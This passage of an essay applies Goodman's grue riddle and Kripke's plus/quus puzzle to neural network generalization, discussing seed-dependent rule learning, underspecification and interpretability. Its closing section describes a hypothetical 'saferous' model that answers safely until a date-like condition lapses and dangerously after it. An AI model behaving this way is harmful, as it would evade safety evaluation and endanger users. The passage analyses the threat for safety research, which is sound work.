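- λ = 20 gives (10⁶)⁻²⁰ = 10⁻¹²⁰.

When the two solutions have equal loss, the learner favours the one with the lower λ by 10⁶⁰ to one. This advantage would vanish if the favoured solution's average loss were higher by 0.00014 per example.

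Under Solomonoff induction, the odds between the green and grue programs stayed at a billion to one however many green emeralds were observed. Here the odds in favour of the solution with the lower λ grow with the number of examples, n. Each new example rules out more of the settings that only approximate a solution, and these settings are ruled out faster around a solution with a higher λ.

This is not a reason to expect green's advantage to keep growing, because λ depends only on how the loss behaves on the training data. The networks f and g agree on the numbers 0 to 9, and small changes to the extra unit in g leave the loss unchanged, so the unit adds nothing to λ. Gradually changing its outgoing weight from −2 to 0 turns g into f without affecting the loss. The two networks therefore lie in the same flat region and have the same λ.

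The remaining preference between f and g comes from the probabilities the learner initially gave to different weights. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), these probabilities affect the comparison only through terms that do not grow with the amount of data. More examples from 0 to 9 would not change the odds between f and g. λ can favour one rule over another only where the rules need different mechanisms to handle the training examples, as counting brackets and checking their nesting may.

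A penalty on large weights does favour f. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping the weights as small as possible already amounts to a strong preference for functions that short programs compute. The result also links the penalty to the choice of programming language, at least for small amounts of data.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the theory is exact for Bayesian learners but does not apply directly to networks trained by gradient descent. However, researchers who estimate λ during ordinary training see it jump at particular moments, as new internal structure forms.

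### Frequency and entrenchment

A function's frequency under random weights resembles entrenchment in two ways. Goodman gave two predicates the same entrenchment if they are true of the same things, even if they are worded differently. Likewise, all weight settings that compute the same function count towards that function's frequency. Both measures can also rank hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well.

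But how often random weights produce a function does not depend on how often people have used it. A freshly initialised network may readily produce a function that nobody has ever used. If people adopted grue and relied on it for a century, it would become well entrenched, while random weights would produce the grue rule no more often than before. Conversely, raising σ from 1 to 8 changes these frequencies without changing what anyone has projected.

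The frequency also does not show that the favoured function is right. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that classical theory has a proof linking small classes of functions to good generalization, but that the newer accounts, which appeal to the simplicity of individual functions, have no such proof. The theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues partly supplies one, but it assumes that a narrow network gives the right answers. Mingard and colleagues instead argue that because networks have succeeded on a broad range of scientific problems, their biases must reflect something about the structure of nature. This inference is reasonable, but it is an induction from past successes.

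A defender of entrenchment might argue that the relevant history is the engineers', not the network's. People chose the architecture and the spread of the initial weights, and they rarely use the chaotic settings. If they avoid those settings because earlier networks with them performed badly, then a new network's bias does partly reflect past experience. But this experience differs from the kind Goodman described, because the engineers kept the settings that gave good predictions, whereas entrenchment depends on how often people have projected a predicate, whether or not they were right.

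## Language networks that follow word order or grammatical structure

Few of the rival functions in the Boolean experiments, each a string of 128 bits, match a rule that anyone would think of. In English grammar, people can state two rival rules in a few words, one based on word order and the other on grammatical structure. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained more than 3,500 networks, most of them on examples that fit both rules. Which rule a network followed depended on details of its design, and sometimes only on the random seed.

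### Two ways to ask a question

To turn "The zebra does chuckle" into a question, an English speaker moves the auxiliary verb "does" to the front. (Auxiliaries are short verbs, such as "do" and "don't", that accompany another verb.) At least two rules describe this step:

- *Move-first* moves the first auxiliary in the sentence.
- *Move-main* moves the auxiliary of the main clause.

Move-main and move-first produce the same question whenever the main clause's auxiliary comes first in the sentence. They produce different questions from "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", because the relative clause "that don't dance" puts another auxiliary ahead of the main one. Move-main moves "do" to the front, giving "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" Move-first moves "don't" instead, giving the ungrammatical "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?"

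The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences that distinguish the two rules, yet all of them learn move-main. He concluded that people are born with a bias towards rules based on grammatical structure. Other linguists dispute how rare such sentences are.

Move-main is correct because English speakers settled on forming questions that way, just as Goodman thought settled practice makes inductive categories right. But a network learns about English practice only from its training examples, which can leave out the sentences that distinguish move-main from other rules.

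McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained networks on sentences built from a vocabulary of 75 words. A marker after each sentence meant either "copy this" or "make this a question". Some of the sentences to copy had a relative clause attached to the subject, but the researchers deliberately included no such sentences among those to turn into questions. The word-order rule and the grammatical rule therefore both fitted every training example. In the test, the networks had to turn sentences with such a clause into questions. The researchers scored only the first word of each question because most networks garbled the rest.

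### Designs that favoured one rule

The main experiment used recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word and keep a list of numbers as a memory. The three types (simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs) update this memory in different ways. Some versions also had *attention*, which lets a network use its record of earlier words while it writes. Location-based attention selects positions in that record without using what is stored there, while content-based attention takes the content into account. The table gives the median share, over 100 runs, of test questions that began with the main clause's auxiliary.

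| Network | No attention | Location-based | Content-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | failed on familiar sentences | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

With location-based attention, GRUs mostly followed grammatical structure and LSTMs mostly followed word order, although engineers often treat the two as interchangeable. One reason for the difference seems to be that a GRU keeps the numbers in its memory between −1 and 1, while part of an LSTM's memory has no such limit. Without the limit, a network can count words more easily, which helps it follow word order. When the researchers imposed the limit on the LSTM, its score for following grammatical structure rose from 5% to 43%, and when they removed it from the GRU, that network's score fell from 78% to 54%.

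A GRU that scores 78% on questions may still lack a general preference for grammatical structure. In another task, networks had to put "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. Every recurrent network that had scored well on questions made the verb agree with the nearest noun, giving "my zebra by the yaks swim". Only a network whose connections matched the correct grammatical tree of each sentence applied the structural rule in both tasks, with scores of 99% and 94%. With incorrect trees, its scores fell to 5% and 7%.

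DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, got networks to follow grammatical structure some of the time without supplying any trees. They gave Transformers a stack, a memory that returns the newest item first. Many programs for analysing grammar use one. Their best network on this measure produced the whole move-main question, not only its first word, with an average probability of 32%. Most earlier networks had almost never done so.

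### One hundred copies of BERT

Changing only the random seed could also change a network's behavior. Among simple recurrent networks with content-based attention, the share of questions that began with the main auxiliary ranged from 17% to 90%. Those networks had learned a tiny artificial language from examples designed to be ambiguous, which left open whether networks trained on ordinary text would vary as much.

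McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested this with BERT, an early Transformer language model from Google. They fine-tuned 100 copies of the pretrained model on the same large collection of sentence pairs to judge whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small final layer.

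On new pairs of the same kind, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the pairs.

The researchers then tested the copies on pairs in which shared words are misleading. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. When the subject and object were swapped like this, the copies scored from 0% to 66%, averaging 19%, where guessing would give 50%. On pairs like "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager", scores ranged from 4% to 76%. The seed made little difference on pairs with a passive verb, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers", where none of the 100 copies scored above 4%.

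McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that training can end at many different sets of weights that fit the data equally well. Later work by Juneja and colleagues supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), they found that copies of BERT that used grammar and copies that relied on shared words lie in separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights. A penalty on large weights could gradually turn g into f because both lay in one flat region, but it would be much less likely to turn one sort of BERT into the other.

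Current language models are far larger than BERT, and size seems to reduce the disagreement. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) followed models that differed only in random seed through training and compared their predictions. The predictions first became more similar, then moved apart, and only those of the larger models later became similar again. But agreement was weaker on rare words than on common ones, and an average over ordinary text gives little weight to the unusual sentences on which two rules differ.

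### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its usual name. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on new examples from the same source as the training data. Similarly, many pairs of numbers solve the equation x + y = 10. If the procedure responds only to performance on data from that source, its choice among the predictors is arbitrary. D'Amour and colleagues found the problem in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

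They distinguish it from cases in which the wrong rule scores better on the training data. One network learned to diagnose skin cancer partly from the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks did predict the diagnosis in the training pictures, so a network that ignored them would have scored worse. Identically trained networks should then all show the same defect. If networks behave differently when only the random seed has changed, the training data did not determine which rule they learned.

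Agreement between seeds does not show that the training data determined the rule, because the networks may all share a bias. LSTMs almost always learned move-first, although their training examples fitted move-main just as well. Disagreement is more informative because it shows that the data and the architecture together did not determine the rule, so the outcome depended on chance.

### Longer training and different sentences

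Researchers have since found several ways to change which rule networks learn for question formation. In early experiments, plain Transformers followed move-first. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, attributed this partly to ending training too soon. Earlier researchers had stopped when scores on familiar sentences levelled off, at which point fewer than 40% of the test questions began with the right word. With much longer training, the average across ten seeds rose to about 80%, although very shallow and very deep networks rarely improved this way.

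The training objective also affects which kind of rule a network learns. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) compared five objectives. Only networks trained to predict every word, including the words of the original statement, consistently favoured structural rules across five tasks. Ahuja and colleagues argue that move-first is simple if the only problem is which verb to move, but that a grammar with nested phrases often gives a simpler account of whole sentences. This preference for simple descriptions of the training data differs from the bias of random weights, which exists before the network sees any data.

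Even so, their networks scored only about 75% on questions on average, and some seeds reached 100% while others fell short. The tie could also persist inside a single network. Ahuja and colleagues took one that followed move-main on 30% of test questions and switched off selected attention units. One selection left a network that followed move-main every time, and another left one that never did. (*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* uses the same task to ask whether a network's internal workings reveal the rule it will follow.)

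Which rule the networks learned depended on the sentences they were trained to copy. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) kept the question examples fixed, varied the copying examples and trained networks from 50 seeds on each mixture. No seed led to move-main when there were no copying examples, or when the copied sentences had relative clauses only at the end. When every copied sentence had a relative clause in the middle, as in the zebra example, the networks strongly favoured move-main.

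This is odd given Goodman's first stage, because a copied sentence comes out the same whichever rule is right for questions, so it neither supports nor violates either hypothesis. Copied sentences may help because predicting a verb separated from its subject by other words requires the network to keep track of the subject, and the network can then use the same grouping to form questions. That resembles Goodman's idea that a predicate can inherit entrenchment from a related one.

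Mixtures of the two kinds of copied sentence produced the clearest ties between rules. Some networks kept switching between rules throughout training. Those that settled followed move-main on either all of the test questions or none, and with some mixtures, which of these happened depended on the random seed.

Qin and colleagues also varied the number of grammatical patterns among the copied sentences. Variety made the networks commit to a general rule, and the kind of sentence determined which one. When all the copied sentences had interrupted subjects, networks trained on fewer than five patterns memorized them, and training was unstable with between five and twenty. With fifty or more, networks reliably learned move-main. But when 99% of the copied sentences had no interruption, greater variety in the remaining 1% led networks to settle on move-first.

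### Patterns of words and a larger vocabulary

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, studied variety in a simpler task. Each input is a three-word example followed by two new words, and the network must add a sixth word that completes the same pattern. After "cup sky cup, red hat" the answer is "red", because the example has the pattern ABA. After "cup sky sky, red hat" the answer is "hat", because the pattern is ABB. (The experiment used arbitrary symbols instead of English words.)

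A network could solve this by comparing the third word with the first two, which works for any words. It could also learn facts about particular words and combinations. With a vocabulary of 50 words, there are only 4,900 possible three-word examples, so each would appear about 400 times in the two million training inputs. With 10,000 words, there are about 200 million possible examples, so most of those in a test would not have appeared in training.

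To test whether a network represented the pattern separately from the words, Li and Webb recorded its internal numbers at the third word and computed one average over many ABA inputs and another over many ABB inputs. Given a new ABA input, they subtracted the ABA average and added the ABB average. If the network then gave the answer that ABB requires, they counted a flip. They did the reverse for ABB inputs.

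When each network first reached 95% accuracy, the flip rate was 0% with 50 words, 5% with 100 and close to 100% with 500 or more. Training on ten patterns instead of two raised the rate for 100 words from 5% to 95%, though the ten patterns were also longer.

Flip rates describe a network's internal workings, so two networks with different flip rates may still give the same answers. Li and Webb therefore also built a case in which the answers differ. During training, some words filled only the A role and the rest filled only the B role. A network could now ignore the pattern and use a shortcut, repeating the fourth word if the third is an A-word and the fifth word otherwise. This shortcut gives the right answer on every training input. In the test, A-words and B-words swapped roles, so the shortcut always gives the wrong answer.

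Networks with a vocabulary of 100 did well on new inputs of the familiar kind but failed the reversed test, while networks with a much larger vocabulary passed both. The larger vocabulary led the networks to learn the pattern rather than the shortcut, even though the shortcut still fitted all the training data.

Li and Webb conclude that data diversity, not architecture, is the main cause. Their best evidence is that a network without attention also reached a flip rate of 100% with 10,000 words, although it took about twice as long as a Transformer to master the task. But their results with 50 words complicate this conclusion. When accuracy levelled off, a network with 12 layers had a flip rate of 0%, while one with two layers had a rate of 96%. The larger network eventually reached a similar rate, after about 6.5 times as much training. Architecture therefore seems to matter much more when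 the data are less varied.

### Ties and entrenchment

When Goodman's rules favor neither of two conflicting hypotheses, a careful gemologist makes no prediction, but a fine-tuned BERT still makes one. Someone with only one copy of the model cannot tell from its answer that fine-tuning with a different random seed would have produced the opposite answer.

An engineer could train several copies and have the system abstain when they disagree. This would restore something like Goodman's verdict but require more computation. It would not catch the errors on passive verbs, because nearly all the copies made them.

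Entrenchment is also a product of accident, but English speakers share that accident because they inherit the same word "green" and so make the same predictions with it. A seed belongs to one training run and contains no record of past projections. In a related contrast, McCoy, Min and Linzen note that people arrive at similar grammars despite hearing different sentences as children, while the copies of BERT learned different rules from identical examples.

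Earlier learning might determine more systematically which rule a network adopts when several fit its training data equally well. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, trained small language models in two stages. The first stage either included or left out sentences showing that a verb agrees with its subject and not with the nearest noun. The second stage always used English text without such sentences. When both stages were in English, including the evidence in the first raised accuracy from 56.0% to 61.5% on test sentences where the two rules give different answers, and guessing would give 50%. When the first stage was in German, the gain was only 1.7 percentage points.

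Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the English experiment with the same grammar but gave every word a new code number in the second stage. The gain shrank to 0.8 points. When 1,000 word pieces kept their old numbers, the gain returned to 5.8 points. Goodman let a new synonym share the old word's entrenchment, but in these models the benefit of earlier learning depended on the code numbers. However, the researchers froze most of each network during the second stage, and a network that could adjust all its weights might connect the old and new numbers more easily.

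Richer data can remove the tie between move-first and move-main. When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that fit only move-main to their original 100,000, the networks learned move-main quickly, and no selection of attention units produced a network that followed move-first.

But DuSell and Cotterell note that "move-first" and "move-main" are "only two of many possible rules". Their plain Transformer usually began a test question with the verb that move-main requires, yet it was more likely to produce a complete move-first question than a complete move-main one. Many of its questions must have followed neither rule.

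One can easily construct a rival rule that also fits the extra examples. Suppose a network moves the second auxiliary if a relative clause follows the subject, and the first auxiliary otherwise. This agrees with move-main on every sentence with at most one relative clause, including the one about the zebras. It fails on "Your zebras that do see the newts that do fly don't chuckle", where the main auxiliary is the third. Examples with two nested clauses would eliminate this rule, but not a similar one that fails only when there are three.

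The reversed test of Li and Webb also does not rule out an alternative rule, in which a network might answer with whichever of the last two words belongs to the same set, A-words or B-words, as the third word. This rule gives the right answer throughout training and when the sets exchange roles. A network would have to learn the set of every word to use it, which becomes harder as the vocabulary grows, so the large-vocabulary networks probably did not rely on it. One could check by giving them inputs whose last two words come from the same set.

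## Networks with the same answers and different internal mechanisms

New test sentences can eliminate some rival rules, but never all of them. Looking inside the network might do better. If the network forms questions by following the steps of move-main, it should follow move-main on every sentence, including those nobody has tried. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out such steps from a network's weights and internal numbers.

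### Adding on a circle

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks that add whole numbers modulo 59. There are only 59² = 3,481 possible pairs of inputs, so one can check every answer.

The paper describes two methods of adding, which are easier to follow modulo 12. Both begin by placing the numbers on a circle, 30° apart, as on a clock face. To add 10 and 3, the *clock* method adds their angles. The number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, which makes 390°, or a full turn plus 30°. That is the position of 1, so the answer is 1. The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, so adding angles requires multiplication:

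cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

The attention mechanism in a Transformer can supply this multiplication.

The *pizza* method takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is at 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. For 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, it is at 195° and close to the edge. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on the same line through the centre. Every other sum has its own line, and together the lines divide the circle into slices. Doubling the angle of the midpoint gives the position of the answer, since twice 15° is 30° and twice 195° is 390°, which is the same position. A network can do this approximately without multiplying its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ordinary units can easily compute absolute values.

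The pizza method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. No two of 59 evenly spaced points are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The formulas for the score that each method gives to a possible answer c show the effect:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

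Here a and b are the inputs, and w is the angle between successive numbers. Both scores are highest when c is the correct sum, but the pizza score shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite positions on the circle. The networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is not nearly opposite on another.

Zhong and colleagues found the pizza method in a Transformer whose attention they had fixed so that it treated all positions equally. On each of the network's three main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula about 75%. A Transformer with ordinary attention seemed to use the clock method. Wider networks switched from pizza to clock at a larger share of ordinary attention. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in clean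 circles.

The two networks give the same correct answer to every possible pair, so they are more like "green" and a newly coined synonym for it than like rival projections. The difference in mechanism matters if someone damages the networks. When Zhong and colleagues cut the pizza network down to three circles, its accuracy fell to 91.4%, and with one circle it fell to 32.8%. The clock network still got every sum right with three circles.

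Researchers disagree about whether the mechanisms even differ. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analysed whole groups of units together in the same two trained networks. In both networks, the units after the attention step responded to the sum of two points on a circle, as in the pizza method. They concluded that the clock method is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a common algorithm, at a more abstract level. Each group of units in these networks narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the groups together leave only one, much as the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 together identify a number from 0 to 14.

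The two networks still differ measurably, for example in how strongly their scores depend on the distance between the inputs. Whether they use two algorithms or two versions of one depends on how much detail a description of the algorithm should include, but the answer doesn't affect anyone's prediction about a sum.

### Plus and quus

These networks have 59 symbols for numbers and no outputs for anything else, which raises the question of whether they add in general. The philosopher Saul Kripke asked a similar question about people in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes the puzzle. Imagine a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*:

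x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

All her past sums fit this suggestion. If it is right, and she wanted to keep using the word as before, she should have answered 5. Kripke thinks the suggestion is crazy, but asks what fact about her makes it false.

Goodman's gemologist knows what "green" and "grue" mean and wants to know which hypothesis her evidence supports. Kripke's sceptic doubts that there is any fact about which function the woman meant, even if she knows everything about her past behaviour and state of mind.

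In arithmetic modulo 59, 68 counts as 9, so 68 + 57 is 7. The network returns 7 for 9 and 57, but the user has to convert 68 to 9 first. Its 3,481 answers fit both addition modulo 59 for all whole numbers and a function that matches it when both numbers are below 59 but returns 5 otherwise.

Training gave each of the 59 symbols its own position on the circle, stored as a separate list of numbers. The circle seems to favour addition because 68 steps around 59 positions end in the same place as 9 steps, but the network has no procedure for taking steps. If an engineer added a symbol for 68 and gave it the same position as 9, the network would add it correctly. If she gave it the position of 20, the network would treat 68 as 20. The rest of the mechanism would be the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine which position is right for 68.

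One popular reply to Kripke appeals to dispositions. On this view, the woman means plus because she would give the sum if asked, even for sums nobody ever asks about. Similarly, a glass can be fragile even if it never breaks. The reply suits networks such as f and g, which are disposed to give different outputs for 12 even if nobody ever enters it.

Kripke objects that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, so nobody is disposed to add them. If we redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers, the woman's dispositions fit both functions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* lists two more objections, systematic errors and normativity. If the woman regularly forgets to carry a digit, her dispositions include wrong answers, and the theory seems to make those answers correct. The normativity objection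 is that meaning plus seems to settle what she ought to say, whereas a disposition concerns what she will say. Kripke also rejects simplicity as an answer, because it may help someone choose between two hypotheses about the woman but isn't the fact that would make one of them true.

The finiteness of a network's dispositions is not much of a problem for someone who only wants to predict its outputs. The addition network has a definite output for every pair of numbers it accepts, and no output to predict for other pairs. Saying that it adds all pairs of numbers goes beyond its outputs and probably reflects what its makers wanted it to do.

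Language models accept much longer numbers as input than they trained on. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) reports that models were almost always right when they added numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research often extended the range of lengths the models could add, but none eliminated the collapse.

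This collapse is ordinary evidence that these models are not disposed to add long numbers. Barman and colleagues say that the plus/quus problem predicts it, which seems too strong, because the sceptic's doubt applies equally to someone who gets every sum right. They are right, though, that good results on somewhat longer sums would not have shown that a model had learned addition for all lengths.

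Kripke's solution is that an answer counts as correct if it survives correction by a community, which is close to Goodman's appeal to settled practice. Barman and colleagues point out that a speaker's community keeps correcting her, while a model under test is checked only against a fixed list of answers. The community's practice also doesn't determine what ability produces the right answers.

### Attention patterns and bracket rules

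Unlike the addition networks, the bracket networks in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* give different answers on unfamiliar inputs, though they agree on familiar ones. The researchers trained 270 Transformers with one to three layers, varying the random seed and the penalty on large weights. Observing each network only on familiar strings, they then looked for something inside it that would predict whether it followed the counting rule or the nesting rule on the test strings.

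They concentrated on *attention heads*. Each head assigns a share of attention to every position in the input, which controls how much that position contributes to the next step. In the string "())(", the third bracket is a violation because closing brackets outnumber opening ones by that point. A string with any violation is not properly nested, even if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. In some networks, a head reliably distinguished violations from other positions by giving them either more or less attention.

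Among the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% rejected more than half of the test strings, as the nesting rule requires. About a third of the networks that behaved this way had no such head, so its absence was a less reliable sign of how a network would behave than its presence.

The researchers also tried to predict the behaviour of networks they had held back. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the presence of a head scored 0.85, and those based only on the network's size and weight penalty scored 0.95. But when the held-back networks had a combination of depth and penalty that none of the others shared, predictions from size and penalty fell to 0.54, while those from the heads scored 0.73. In 79 networks trained to form English questions, heads that attended to the main auxiliary predicted the use of move-main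 with a score of 0.76.

The heads do not always help carry out the nesting rule. The researchers tested this by forcing every head in the bracket networks to spread its attention evenly. Networks with heads that singled out violations then followed the nesting rule less often, as expected if those heads help carry it out. But networks with a more common type, called *sign-matching* heads, followed it more often, so these heads had interfered with the rule even though their presence was a sign of it. Sign-matching heads attend more to violations if the string ends with a surplus of closing brackets, and more to the other positions if it does not. In the question networks, evening out the relevant heads' attention changed the results by less than one percentage point.

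Earlier work makes this less surprising. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) reports that networks that handle brackets well do not usually show the attention patterns expected from the standard parsing method. Its theory predicts that a network can handle brackets even with completely even attention. Other parts of the network can then process the brackets, and a pattern in one attention head may be a by-product.

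The researchers accept this. They want to predict behaviour, and they compare their method to genetic studies that link red hair to painkiller tolerance. A correlation can be useful without identifying a cause. But the prediction then relies on an induction from tested networks to the next one, and the fall from 0.85 to 0.73 shows that this induction is less reliable for unfamiliar kinds of network.

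Some one-layer networks followed an unintended third rule. They accepted a test string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it misclassifies about a quarter of them. The researchers suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that later training suppressed it only on the familiar strings. It appeared in 18 of the 30 one-layer networks trained without a penalty on large weights, and in none of the 60 trained with one. The rule resembles the extra unit in g, which the same penalty would shrink.

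### Too many explanations

Even if we set correlations aside and accept only explanations that pass strict causal tests, there may still be too many of them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", the operation in the corner-pixel rule x ⊕ y. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively for explanations of certain kinds.

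The researchers first removed units and connections in every possible combination. In 85 cases, the remaining part, called a *circuit*, still answered every test input correctly. They then looked for ways to interpret every unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", consistent with the unit's activity. On average, each circuit had about 536 such interpretations.

Méloux and colleagues also started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network. An algorithm can compute "exclusive or" in several ways. It can check that at least one input is 1 but not both, or that either the first is 1 without the second or the second is 1 without the first. To test whether certain units represent a step in an algorithm, researchers replace the units' values with those they would have for a different input, and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues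 tested two algorithms. Both passed perfectly, and together they matched the network in 159 different ways.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an explanation in favor of a simpler but completely different one. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. All these networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may be different, though they think someone would have to show why.

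A pragmatist might not mind having many explanations. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics seem to describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations of networks could likewise be judged by how well they support prediction and control.

This works only if the explanations agree about the inputs that matter. The test inputs were close to 0 or 1, but the network also accepts 0.5 and 7. A circuit with some connections removed is a different function from the full network, so it may give different outputs for those numbers. Two circuits that pass every test can therefore be rival projections of the network's behaviour to untested inputs.

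### The regress and the weights

Any description of a mechanism also generalizes from observed inputs to unobserved ones, so it faces the same difficulty. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network follows the counting rule or the nesting rule, and she finds a head that has singled out violations in every string she has tried. This supports the descriptions "the head singles out violations" and "the head singles out violations in strings like these and does something else in others" equally. She could examine the units that feed into the head, but if she records only how they respond to the same strings, she will face the same choice again.

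Kripke's sceptic argues similarly. If the woman says she learned a general rule for adding, the sceptic asks how she knows what the words of that rule meant, since they too have been used only a finite number of times.

This problem occurs in practice in the bracket networks. When the input changed from familiar strings to test strings, a quarter of the sign-matching heads began to favour violations consistently, although such heads should favour the other positions in every test string. Causal tests were also unreliable. Flattening the attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had substantial effects on the test strings, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24).

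The best reply is that a network's weights are fully known, at least to whoever has the file. Together with the architecture, they determine the output for every input, so there is no need to guess at a hidden mechanism. Take the earlier formula for g:

g(x) = max(0, x) − 2 · max(0, x − 10)

For x between 0 and 10, the last term is zero and g returns x. Above 10, it returns x − 2(x − 10), which is 20 − x. This proves what g returns for every positive number, including those nobody has tried, while the gemologist has no such proof about the color of unexamined emeralds.

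I think this stops the regress for g, but it doesn't for most descriptions of large networks, because nobody has derived those descriptions from the weights. Researchers can run a network on any input, but they want a short description because it would cover inputs they haven't thought of. When they support that description with a sample of inputs, it is an inductive hypothesis, even though they know exactly the weights it summarizes.

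A proof about the formula also assumes that the computer carries it out correctly. A standard 64-bit floating-point number can't exceed about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, so no ordinary computer running f copies every positive number. Kripke pointed out that real adding machines are finite and sometimes break, and that whether an odd output is a malfunction depends on what the designer intended.

A researcher who knows a network's mechanism can tell whether the network has ended up like f or like g, but someone still has to decide which of them is right, so knowing the mechanism doesn't replace entrenchment.

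### From one network to another

Researchers who understand one network usually hope their findings will apply to others. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what would justify that hope. He first points out that mechanisms in two networks can be "the same" in several respects. They might do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, occupy the same layer, connect to other parts in the same way, or correspond to similar regions in weight space.

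Trott tested two of these respects on four sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available language models, with nine random seeds for each size. He looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding piece of text. In all four sizes, these heads began to appear after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion pieces of text. Their location varied more between seeds. In the smallest models, for example, the strongest heads were in the third layer for some seeds and the fourth for others. A finding about when such a head forms would therefore extend to another seed better than a finding about its location.

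The test was deliberately easy, since all the models had the same training data and closely related architectures. Trott also identified the heads by their attention patterns, without checking what they contribute to the models' predictions. As the sign-matching heads show, a head's attention pattern can suggest a different role from the one found by removing the head.

One objection is that automated tools may soon analyse each new network from scratch, so nobody would need to extrapolate from old ones. Trott replies that to make sense of the results, researchers would still need a theory of which networks are alike. This is close to Goodman's problem, with networks in place of emeralds. "Transformers trained on English text" and "networks examined so far" may both describe the sample, and a finding could hold throughout one class but not the other.

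Trott suggests looking for mechanisms closely tied to what the network is trained to do. His main example is the *induction head*, which helps a model find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it then will follow it again. Text often repeats itself, so this is useful to almost any model that learns to predict text. Researchers therefore have a reason to expect induction heads in a new language model, and that reason doesn't depend on anyone having made such a prediction before.

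## A safety rule that lapses on a certain date

Developers cannot predict from a large language model's weights how it will behave in every situation, so they judge its safety mainly by the answers it has given so far. In training they reward it for refusing dangerous requests, and they expect it to refuse similar requests from the public. In an appendix to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland point out that Goodman's riddle applies to this expectation.

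A *saferous* model gives safe answers while some condition E holds and dangerous ones otherwise. E can be any condition that holds throughout training and fails at some later point, such as "the date is before 1 January 2030". If a developer trains a model on 10,000 safe answers, those answers fit the saferous rule as well as they fit the rule "always answer safely", because E held for all of them. The two rules differ only on prompts that arrive after E has failed.

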